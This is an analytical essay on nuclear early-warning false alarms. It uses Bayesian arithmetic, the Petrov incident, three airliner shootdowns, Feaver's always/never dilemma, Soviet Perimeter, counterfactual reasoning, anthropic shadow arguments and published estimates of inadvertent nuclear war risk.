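The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2.67 a year, and none involved an actual attack. Suppose there was also a 1 percent chance of a surprise attack each year, and that any attack was certain to set off an alarm. Over 100 such years, there would be, on average, 267 false alarms and one attack. Only about 0.4 percent of alarms would then be due to an attack, however well the equipment was working.

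Suppose a second sensor would detect 95 percent of attacks and wrongly confirm 1 percent of false alarms. It would detect nothing in about 264 of the 267 false alarms, but would have only a 5 percent chance of missing the one attack. If it detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to roughly one in 5,000.

In a crisis, an attack is more likely even before an alarm sounds, so an alarm is more likely to be real. Suppose the chance of attack during one week of a crisis is 10 percent, while false alarms arrive at their usual rate of about one every 20 weeks. In 100 such weeks there would be ten attacks and about five false alarms, so an alarm would more often be real than false.

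| What the officers know | Chance of attack, calm year | Chance of attack, crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| One serious alarm | 0.4% | 66% |
| The second sensor is working but silent | 0.02% | 9% |
| The second sensor confirms the alarm | 26% | 99.5% |

The silent sensor divides the odds of an attack by about 20 in both columns. In calm conditions this makes a remote possibility negligible, but in the crisis week it still leaves about one chance in 11 that missiles are on their way. That is a poor reason to fire, though many commanders would send their bombers into the air, where the other side could see them.

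On these figures, an attack in calm conditions is still less likely than a false alarm, even after a second sensor confirms the warning. That result depends heavily on how often the second sensor wrongly confirms a false alarm. If it did so for only one false alarm in 10,000, which is closer to what the analysts at McDonnell Douglas believed, confirmation would raise the chance of attack to 97 percent.

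The other inputs are uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues give either zero or two threat assessment conferences for every year from 1977 to 1983, but Odom called the alert of June 1978 the third that year. That pace implies about six a year, in which case one alarm in calm conditions would mean an attack only about 0.2 percent of the time. Frequent false alarms make each alarm weaker evidence of an attack, and to that extent an officer's distrust is sound.

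The chance of a surprise attack is the weakest of these numbers because nobody can measure it. An article in War on the Rocks criticises an American review of nuclear policy for assuming the threat of a surprise attack rather than proving it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that they may be "fuzzy" when little evidence supports them. If the yearly chance were a tenth of what was assumed, the figures for a single alarm and for a silent second sensor would also fall to about a tenth.

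Petrov put the chance of a real attack at about even. Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Nobody has established that the Soviet system gave serious alarms as often as the American one, but if it did, an alarm alone would justify even odds only for someone who already thought there was about a 5 percent chance of attack that week. Even odds would look far too high to someone who thought Soviet and American leaders were behaving normally, though they might not have looked too high in the autumn of 1983.

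### What changes in a crisis

Requiring less evidence during a crisis can be reasonable, because one alarm should count for more if an attack really has become likely, as the table shows. But it would be a mistake to ignore a working sensor that detects nothing. Blair's rule would still allow high confidence in that case, even though the chance of attack in the example is only 9 percent.

Soviet and Russian procedures may have handled this a little better. Barrett and colleagues quote a book edited by Podvig, according to which an attack signal could rest on radar data alone in some conditions. The criteria might then be stricter and the tracking time longer, so officers would at least need stronger evidence from the radar. The American rules became looser in another respect. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses covers warning of shorter-range missiles abroad, and requires an operator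 in peacetime to take two separate actions before releasing a report. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one, which saves seconds when a mistaken report would be most believable.

Crises also produce more false alarms, and an officer who remembered this would be better able to resist one. If false alarms became ten times as common during the crisis week, the probability that a single alarm meant an attack would fall from 66 to 16 percent. If the second sensor then detected nothing, the probability would be about 1 percent. Nobody knows how much more common false alarms actually become, and officers on duty could not work it out, but they might notice that forces on alert were doing many unfamiliar things.

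The declared level of confidence still matters. According to War on the Rocks, the Biden administration kept a "launch-under-attack" option that begins when sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat. If that phrase refers only to the sensors, as it seems to have during the Mount Hebo alert, a president could mistake it for the chance that the country is under attack.

### Which reasons could become rules

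Hart and Goldwater saw a good case for checklists, because officers under the pressure of a real attack would need procedures worked out in advance. Several of the officers' reasons could go on a checklist. Others depend on knowledge of the opponent, and at least one would be dangerous to write down.

| Reason for disbelief | Could it be a rule? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor is working but silent | Yes; SAC told its duty officer to compare the two sources after June 1980 | The sensor may be blinded, or it may be too early for it to see anything |
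| The sensors report in the wrong order | Yes, with expected times for each | The attack may come from an unexpected direction |
| Displays disagree or jump about | Yes, if the posts compare them by voice | A real attack may begin amid stray data |
| The equipment has a poor record | Partly, by publishing how often it errs | Officers may dismiss a true alarm |
| The launch has an innocent explanation | Partly, where the other side gives notice | An exercise or test may be cover for an attack |
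| There are too few missiles | Yes, but at some risk | A small first strike may precede a large one |

When officers have advance notice of a launch, they can use a checklist to identify it as harmless. The 2011 instruction has a separate category for planned American and Canadian launches and scheduled foreign launches that use North American test ranges. It also sorts these launches by whether the sensors are likely to detect them. Officers can look up such a launch instead of guessing at intentions. For an unannounced Soviet training launch like the one in March 1980, officers had only their experience of earlier launches to go on.

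"Too few missiles" is the hardest reason to turn into a rule, because an attacker could exploit it. Marsh described how Soviet submarines might open a war by firing at Washington, NORAD and SAC, with flight times of 4 to 15 minutes. Hitting three targets would not take many missiles, and paralyzing American forces even temporarily would allow time for an all-out ICBM attack. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere would also create an electromagnetic pulse that disrupted long-range communications, and Marsh estimated that this could happen about seven minutes after a submarine launch.

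Bayes' rule shows how quickly the reason could lose its value. Suppose that one attack in 100 would open with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms show so few. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack by 50, making it stronger evidence against an attack than the silent sensor in the earlier example. But if an enemy learned that officers dismissed small numbers, and chose to open half of its possible attacks that way, five missiles would be as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, and the number would no longer help officers tell the two apart.

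Petrov's version was sounder than this objection suggests. His screen showed ICBMs from an American base, which would take about half an hour to arrive, long enough for Soviet leaders to react. An enemy hoping to kill them before they could respond would have used missiles with a shorter flight. A careful rule would therefore have to account for where the missiles came from as well as how many there were.

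The rule's instructions to officers would also matter. Five warheads could destroy only a small part of either country's missile force, so leaders would lose little by waiting for radar confirmation, unless the warheads were aimed at the leaders themselves. A small number of warheads is therefore a good reason to delay a launch, but officers would still have good reason to pass on the alarm, because a small attack would most likely be aimed at the leaders, who most need to take shelter.

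## What human discretion costs: wrong calls and refused orders

An officer who is free to reject a false warning can also believe one despite good evidence against it, or dismiss a true one. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so the best records of people wrongly believing in an attack come from air defence. Official inquiries into three airliner shootdowns established much of what the crews saw and how long they had to decide.

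### Three airliners

Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul drifted off course for more than five hours without its crew noticing. It crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet fighters failed to intercept it, and then Sakhalin Island, where another fighter shot it down. All 269 people aboard died. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, had access to recordings from the Soviet command centres for its *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993).

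Soviet commanders assumed the intruder was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane, because one had been flying near the airliner's path off Kamchatka. They had time to check, since radars on Sakhalin tracked the plane for about 40 minutes. Someone suggested four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, although a 747 also has four engines. Nine minutes before the missiles struck, an air defence officer said it might be a passenger plane. The command confirmed the order to destroy it anyway, saying a plane without lights could not be carrying passengers. A minute later the fighter pilot reported that the plane's lights were on. His controllers told him to flash his own lights and fire a warning burst, but they soon repeated the order to destroy the plane, which was about to leave Soviet airspace.

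Nobody called the airliner on the emergency radio frequency. The Soviet fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, later said that changing frequency would have cut him off from his controllers. He fired more than 200 warning rounds, but ICAO noted that he had no tracers, which would have been easier to see at night. The Soviet side mistook the airliner's routine climb for an evasive manoeuvre. The Aviationist's *Tragedy on the way home* quotes a 1991 interview in which Osipovich said he had seen two rows of windows and known that the plane was a civilian Boeing. He said he had not told his controllers because "they did not ask me". On the recordings, he reported that it was too dark to identify the type of plane, though he may have seen more as he got closer.

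The Air Defence Forces also ran one of the command posts that Podvig counts as a check on Petrov's report. The officers on Sakhalin had a different job, but their decisions suggest that a higher command post might not act on a well-founded doubt.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

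The error began when an operator left his identification equipment set to the area of the airport for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus took off. The equipment probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14 fighter. The ship's main computer system recorded only a civilian code for the Airbus and showed it climbing steadily, to almost 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired its first missile. But several crew members said it was descending, and an officer told Rogers it was diving toward the ship. That officer could have read the true altitude from the console in front of him, but he later said he had had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

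Fogarty asked two navy medical specialists how trained people could have misread a working display. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Crist thought the false report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because so much else about the aircraft had seemed threatening.

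Rogers received one correct warning, from an officer who jumped up and told him that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. A sailor checked the published schedule but missed the flight, which Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. Rogers's superior approved the attack on the condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no data of his own to check the identification.

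The captain of the *Sides*, a frigate nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting fighter radar signals. Some of his crew had identified it as an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims. The *Sides* was in less danger than the *Vincennes*, so the two decisions are not a fair test of the two captains. Still, they support the idea that it matters who is on duty, and they show how risky that is. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computer. However, the navy was investigating its own officers, and Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action.

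On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. The unit had moved during the night, and its crew had probably failed to realign its radar with north. The airliner, climbing away from Tehran's international airport to the southeast, therefore seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) reports that the operator fired 43 seconds after apparently mistaking the plane for a cruise missile. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

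According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. About 20 seconds later he fired without the order from the centre that the rules required, and half a minute after that he fired again. The airliner's transponder was working normally. Nine other flights had left the airport that night, and according to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, an online copy of the Canadian report, they would probably also have appeared to come from the southwest. The operator could have noticed from them that his bearings were wrong. The Canadian investigators accepted that he had probably acted without permission, but also blamed the officials who put the unit on high alert beside an international airport and kept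 the airspace open.

In the Iranian case, obeying the rule would have saved the airliner. In the American case, the crew did not use the correct information their computer had, whereas Petrov rightly distrusted a false warning from his. More time would probably have helped Rogers, but the Soviet commanders had 40 minutes and still dismissed their doubts.

These cases don't show how often people make such mistakes, because the inquiries took place only after airliners had been shot down. By Fogarty's count, more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, and American ships let almost all of them pass. Air defence crews also face a pressure that missile-warning officers do not, because their target may kill them or escape within minutes. They can fire without involving a head of government.

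An American crew had made the opposite mistake in the same waters a year earlier. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired in its own defence. American commanders then received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them. Fogarty listed the memory of the *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Unless a crew also gets better information, rules that make it less likely to hold fire against an attacker will make it more likely to shoot at an airliner.

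### Always and never

Nuclear commanders face the same trade-off in a harder form. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, and never to go off or be used without an order. Locks, codes and rules that require two people to act together make unauthorised use less likely, but each adds a way for a valid order to fail. Giving lower commanders the means and authority to fire makes retaliation more certain but also makes unauthorised use easier.

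"Never" in Feaver's sense does not cover a launch that a president authorises because of a false alarm. At that point, only someone who disobeyed the order could prevent the launch. An officer who disobeyed would be overruling an elected leader, perhaps with less information than the leader had.

Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman launch officer in 1973 when he asked how he could know that an order to fire had come from a sane president. The codes could be used to verify who had sent an order, but not whether it was lawful or sensible. The US Air Force took him off the course. A board of inquiry heard the argument that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and the Air Force discharged him. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum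 recounts the case in *How the End Begins* (2011).

Hering had not refused an order, and his question was reasonable. But the Air Force had a reason for not wanting launch crews to decide such things for themselves. Five launch centres shared control of a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and normally any two could fire them. Suppose, for illustration, that each crew had a one in five chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the crews that refused did nothing, a launch would fail only if at least four refused, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time. If they also sent the order that blocks a launch, and the block held, one refusal would be enough, and the launch would fail about 67 percent of the time.

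Both percentages apply equally to valid and mistaken orders, because a crew with nothing but a code cannot tell them apart. Discretion helps only when the person who has it can refuse mistaken orders more often than valid ones. This favours giving discretion to officers at warning centres and command posts, who can compare sensors, over relying on launch crews to catch a president's mistake. A launch crew can sometimes have evidence of its own, as in Bordne's disputed story from Okinawa, where the alert level and the targets did not fit the order.

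Hesitation could also weaken deterrence. A country threatens retaliation to persuade its enemy not to attack, but once the attack has happened, firing back may not save anyone at home. An officer could reasonably see no point in killing millions of people on the other side. If the enemy expected enough officers to think this way, a first strike would look less dangerous. Strict training and automatic obedience are meant to convince the enemy that officers will fire.

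The argument is sound but incomplete, because an enemy would have to count on nearly everyone refusing. Soviet planners had expected to retaliate effectively with a small fraction of their mobile launchers, so no sensible attacker would rely on a few officers' doubts to prevent retaliation. An attacker might have more hope if it could give all the officers the same reason to doubt, for example by feeding false data into the warning system until they stopped trusting it.

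### When the attack is real

Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers of 3 June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with the same kind of false data. The wiring suggests that the direct satellite feeds to SAC and the Pentagon would still have shown a real launch. But radar confirmation of a Soviet ICBM attack would have come through NORAD, over the same circuits that had just been showing random numbers of missiles, unless someone there passed it on by voice. Officers who had decided that the numbers were nonsense might have lost minutes before believing real ones.

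The usual reply is that a lost minute matters much less than a mistaken launch, because nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. The United States had missile submarines that an attacker could not find, so it could have waited for explosions and still retaliated.

The reply can be made more exact. Let p be the chance that an attack is real, D the harm from responding late to a real attack, and W the harm from launching when there is none. Firing at once is the better choice only if

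p × D > (1 − p) × W

If W is 100 times D, leaders should wait unless they are more than 99 percent sure. Under the earlier illustrative figures, only an alarm confirmed by a second sensor during a crisis would meet that threshold. If W and D were equal, anything above 50 percent would be enough, and one unconfirmed alarm in a crisis would qualify. A force that can survive an attack keeps D small, so officers have more room to wait when they doubt an alarm.

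The reply fails when delay could do serious harm. Bombers on the ground, for example, have only minutes to escape. An officer who doubts an alarm can still help protect them and the country's leaders by reporting both the alarm and his doubts, as Petrov in effect did.

The more serious difficulty is that surviving submarines and missiles still need someone to order their use. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. After that, the country would have depended mainly on aircraft that had taken off in time. If the leaders were dead or cut off, a late launch might be impossible. Eisenhower had authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, which makes waiting less risky but increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake.

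Soviet designers built Perimeter in the 1980s because they feared that an American strike would kill the political leaders and wreck the central control system before anyone could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, the system could act under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A small crew in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

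The available evidence indicates that people had to take the last step in a launch through Perimeter, the Soviet system often called a doomsday machine. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, which was rejected. The evidence comes mostly from former Soviet officials and officers, and Russia has not released records that could confirm it. Bruce Blair was uneasy even about the crewed version because it left launch orders to a few people and so much automation.

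A Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on a warning, since retaliation would follow even if he was killed while he waited. In that respect, the system made false alarms less dangerous. But the crew faced Feaver's dilemma almost alone. A crew free to refuse might prevent a disaster after an accidental explosion and a communications failure, though an enemy might hope it would also refuse after a real attack. If the crew had orders to fire whenever the conditions were met, its presence added little protection.

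## What can be inferred from disasters that did not happen

Whether officers should be free to refuse depends partly on how often they would use that freedom well. No known false alarm has ended in a nuclear launch, but a record without failures is hard to interpret. Claims that an officer prevented a war depend on what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. The known cases are also few and became public for particular reasons, and if one had led to nuclear war, there might be far fewer people alive to study the others.

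### The chain behind "averted a war"

To say that a refusal averted a general nuclear war is to say that several further things would have happened without it.

| Link in the chain | What might have broken it |
|---|---|
| Someone was about to take a step toward launch | Witnesses may have misremembered or exaggerated |
| Another person in the same seat would have gone along | Most trained officers may have had the same doubts |
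| No later check would have stopped the launch | Other command posts, missing codes, a weapon that failed |
| The other side would have replied with nuclear weapons | Its leaders might have taken the first use for an accident |
| The exchange would have grown into a general war | Both sides might have stopped |

If each of the five links has a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain has a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If each link has an 80 percent chance, the whole chain has a 33 percent chance. Even someone who is 90 percent sure of each link should be only 59 percent sure of the full story.

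This arithmetic can also make a danger look too small. The links are not independent if the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose the two sides were equally likely to be tense, giving every link an 80 percent chance, or calm, giving every link a 20 percent chance. The average for each link is still 50 percent, but the chance of the whole chain is 16 percent, about five times the earlier figure, because nearly all the risk lies in the tense case. A sceptic can also shrink the product by dividing the story into more steps. And a crisis may offer many routes to war. If ten independent routes each have a 3 percent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is about one in four.

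Historians and political scientists have worked out rules for counterfactual arguments, several of which Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin collected in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A good counterfactual changes as little of the real past as possible. The change must be compatible with everything the writer leaves in place, and each later step needs a cause that historians have reason to believe in.

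Putting Arkhipov on a different submarine or another officer on Petrov's shift easily passes the first of these tests. An American invasion of Cuba is a much larger change, because Kennedy would have had to decide differently, and whatever changed his mind might also have changed what Khrushchev did.

Blight and Lang (2018), who organised conferences of former American, Soviet and Cuban officials, wrote a well-known account of a possible invasion of Cuba. They separate what happened in the missile crisis from its "virtual history", the war that did not happen. The distinction is useful, but they do not keep to it. Their summary of the crisis ends with Soviet and Cuban forces using short-range nuclear weapons against the invaders, after which an American nuclear response "would likely have followed" and "Armageddon would have commenced then and there". They then write that documents, testimony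 and scholarship support every claim in the summary. Documents can establish that the Soviet Union sent 162 warheads to Cuba, but not how Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear attack on the invasion force.

The earlier steps in that chain are also uncertain. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let the Soviet commander in Cuba, Issa Pliyev, use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing, but nobody signed or sent it. Sergey Radchenko writes in Engelsberg Ideas that it takes "quite an imaginative leap" to get from this draft to Pliyev firing the weapons.

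Radchenko also argues that no one can put a number on something that did not happen. He is right that such a number can't be a measurement, but estimating the probability of each step that could have led to war is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If one historian gives B-59 a 1 percent chance of starting a war and another gives it 30 percent, they may agree about everything except whether Kennedy would have replied with nuclear weapons.

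### Which alarms anyone hears about

Alarms that frighten a roomful of people are better documented, by witnesses and perhaps in a memoir, than alarms that an officer dismisses in ten seconds, which leave at most a line in a log. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars, but secrecy has probably kept others off the list. Even for the relatively open United States, Barrett and colleagues had annual counts of warning conferences only for 1977 to 1983, and they suspect that NORAD has since chosen not to release any.

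The missing cases distort the picture in more than one way. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 serious false alarms. In 90, the duty officer saw at once that the alarm was false. In eight, the officer agonised and then rejected it. In the last two, the officer wrongly confirmed it and a superior cancelled it. The eight would make the best stories, the 90 would attract little attention, and the armed forces would have a strong motive to hide the two. Readers who knew only the eight would overestimate both how often officers struggle to decide and how reliably they decide correctly.

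Radchenko writes that historians also have a reason to "spice up" their findings, because the public wants drama and clear lessons. He adds, less cynically, that it seems responsible to warn readers that the world came close to disaster, and that a historian who has done so cannot be blamed later for failing to foresee a danger.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from surviving cases when the failures are missing. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the example of a man who finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this says almost nothing about the diet, since he could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The strength of the evidence from a run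 of successes therefore depends on how the cases were chosen. A list of famous refusals resembles the group of centenarians, while a log in which NORAD counted every possible threat before anyone knew how it would end is closer to the random sample.

### Whether anyone would be left to count

Some philosophers and scientists have argued for a stronger effect. If a large enough nuclear war would have left nobody to study history, everyone who studies history will find that no such war happened, however likely it was. This is an observer selection effect, in which the existence of observers limits what they can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom warned on these grounds in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare.

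Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) quantify the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 200 such worlds, 100 have the disaster, and people survive in ten of those. That leaves people in 110 worlds, only ten of which, or one in 11, have the disaster in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance by counting would get one in 11, but the real chance is 5.5 times as high. The paper uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the disasters that nobody could find in their own past.

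Thomas thinks this leaves out half of the evidence. The survivors know how many disasters they have found, but they also know that they have survived this long, which would be unlikely in a very dangerous world. Suppose they look back over 11 periods and find one disaster, and the chance of surviving any disaster is again 10 percent. They compare a one in two chance of disaster in each period with a one in 11 chance.

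- If they take their survival for granted, finding a single disaster favours the higher chance, by about four to one.
- A world with the higher chance would have lasted through 11 periods only about one time in 700, and a world with the lower chance about two times in five. Their survival therefore favours the lower chance by about 280 to one.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to one.

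They would also get the lower chance by dividing the number of disasters by the number of periods. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel over a long record, so counting works as well as it does for coin tosses. He also imagines an observer on Mars, who would have survived whatever happened on Earth. Given the same records, the Martian should reach the same estimate as the people on Earth, which suggests that the survivors' inability to observe their own extinction does not affect the estimate.

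An online essay, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. SSA is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. The essay starts by treating two worlds as equally likely, one in which a cold war has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction and one in which the chance is 10 percent. Humanity survives in the dangerous world one time in 100 and in the safer world 90 times in 100, so people who survive a cold war should favour the safer world by 90 to one. A rival rule, which gives more weight to worlds with more people in them, leads to the same answer.

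That result depends heavily on the assumed 99 percent chance of extinction in the dangerous world. If that chance were 50 percent, survival would favour the safer world by only 1.8 to one, and the dangerous world would still have a probability of 36 percent. Human survival is therefore much weaker evidence against an even chance of extinction than against near-certain extinction.

For nuclear weapons the effect is probably small, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors, some of whom would write about them. With a 10 percent chance of war and a 90 percent chance that historians survive it, the formula used by Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction factor of 1.1 rather than 5.5. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters, and thought that deep history offers little evidence about man-made ones. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reports a related observation by Michael Vassar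 that if nuclear wars were very likely and usually survivable, most people ought to find themselves living after one.

The dispute has practical consequences because some people who estimate the risk of nuclear war apply the correction. Baum and colleagues cite *Anthropic Shadow* as a reason to think the risk is higher than the historical record suggests. Thomas's objection is a good reason not to adjust the estimate this way, but the record is still missing cases that were kept secret or forgotten.

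Observer selection also does not explain why no war happened. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares the question to that of someone soaked by a sprinkler who asks why they are wet. A dry person would not be asking, but that does not explain who turned on the water. The explanation for the absence of war has to come from causes such as launch procedures, leaders' fears, officers' judgment and chance.

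### How little a run of successes proves

There is a standard way to ask how high a risk could be when nothing has gone wrong yet. If each event has a chance p of ending in a launch, and the events are independent, then n events in a row will pass without a launch with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

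If the true chance of a launch per incident were higher than u, a run of n incidents without a launch would happen less than one time in 20. Unless n is small, u is close to 3 divided by n.

The difficult part is choosing n.

| Events counted, none of which led to a launch | n | 95% upper bound on the chance of launch per event |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 4 | 53% |
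| An imagined list of ten serious false alarms | 10 | 26% |
| The cases in the Chatham House study | 13 | 21% |
| Detections that might have threatened North America, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |
| All missile display conferences in the same 18 months | 3,850 | 0.08% |

People can make the system look dangerous by counting four events or safe by counting 3,850, without any error in arithmetic. Counting four means assuming that only an alarm that brought in senior officers could have led to a launch, while counting 3,850 means assuming that a routine test launch by a friendly country tells us something about a computer fault that shows hundreds of missiles.

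The small percentages can also mean a high yearly risk. The 147 detections came in 18 months, so a 2 percent chance of launch at each would mean about two mistaken launches a year, as would a 0.08 percent chance at each of the 3,850 conferences. Nobody believes the risk was that high, but 18 months without a launch cannot rule it out. Only a longer record can, because dividing the same months into more events adds no evidence. Barrett and colleagues count the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 as 37 trials without an inadvertent nuclear war, which gives an upper bound of 8 percent a year. They admit that many readers will think even this is too high to be much of a test.

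The formula also treats the events as alike, although NORAD repaired its equipment after 1980 and an alarm is more believable in a crisis than on a quiet night. Nearly all the counted events took place in calm conditions, so even a thousand such events would be weak evidence of how likely leaders would be to fire on a false alarm during a crisis like that of October 1962.

### Attempts to estimate the risk

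Researchers can estimate the chance of nuclear war, despite the lack of past cases, by dividing the path to war into stages, some of which have happened. Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer, did this in 2008 for a war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. According to Baum and colleagues, he counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that one in three would become a full crisis. He put the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and used the same range for the chance that this use would grow into a full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance of full-scale war each year.

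Only one of Hellman's three starting events, the Cuban missile crisis, became a crisis of that kind. The other two were a threat by Reagan to blockade Cuba again and NATO's plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event, or five.

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of inadvertent war, in which a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. They multiply the rate of false alarms by the chance that officers pass an alarm up to the national leaders, and then by the chance that the leaders launch. They do this separately for calm periods and crises, and include the possibility that a terrorist nuclear explosion is mistaken for an attack by the other country. Because many of the numbers are uncertain, they draw each one from a range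 and repeat the calculation 10,000 times.

| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | None or two | American figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, with low values likelier | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
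| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | None |

The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The top of that range is 350 times the bottom. At 0.02 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in 37 years is less than 1 percent, and at 7 percent a year it is over 90 percent. Survival is some evidence against the highest values, but most of the range remains plausible.

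The figures in the last two rows of the table formally express ignorance and should not be read as findings about presidents. With no cases, the model treats every chance of launch between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, so on average half of the false alarms that reached a leader in a crisis would end in a launch. After one case without a launch, the average falls to one in three. Barrett and colleagues say that their ranges and trends deserve more weight than any particular number.

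The model also rests on the assumption that the Soviet Union and Russia handled warnings much as the United States did. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, the Soviet share of the risk from ordinary false alarms was far lower than the model implies. But the model may also leave out kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which would make the actual risk higher. It does not include the character of the officer on duty, so it cannot be used to estimate how much an independent-minded officer lowers the risk.

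The comparisons between policies are more useful, because some of the doubtful inputs affect both sides. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast would give leaders more time to resolve an alarm. In the main version of the model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year if one country does this, and to 0.3 percent if both do. If both countries took their missiles off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the risk would fall by about half.

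The model also shows how hard it is to learn from near misses. Reducing the number of false alarms lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect. Each alarm that officers did not pass on to the leaders counts as evidence that they will not pass on the next one, and fewer alarms provide less of this evidence. Someone could easily draw the absurd conclusion that more false alarms would be reassuring.

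The results also depend on how inadvertent conflict is defined. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* defines it more broadly, as a conflict that begins when a country misreads an event as an attack or a provocation. The hunt for B-59 would fit this definition, but a model built around warning conferences cannot include it.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war and found 14, from accidental explosions to conventional wars that escalate, but they declined to give a probability of nuclear war. To estimate it from their list of incidents, they would have needed to know how close each had come to war, and they saw that specialists disagreed. Chatham House thought many had come quite close, while Bruno Tertrais thought none had. Counting nuclear wars would not help either, because there had been only one in 72 years, the Second World War, and it began before anyone had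 nuclear weapons.

### What one caught alarm can prove

A single case is enough to prove that a type of failure is possible, regardless of how the case came to light or how many others remain secret. Known cases show that test data can appear on live warning displays, a satellite can register sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and a faulty circuit can produce false warnings of thousands of missiles. Engineers can look for the same weaknesses in other systems.

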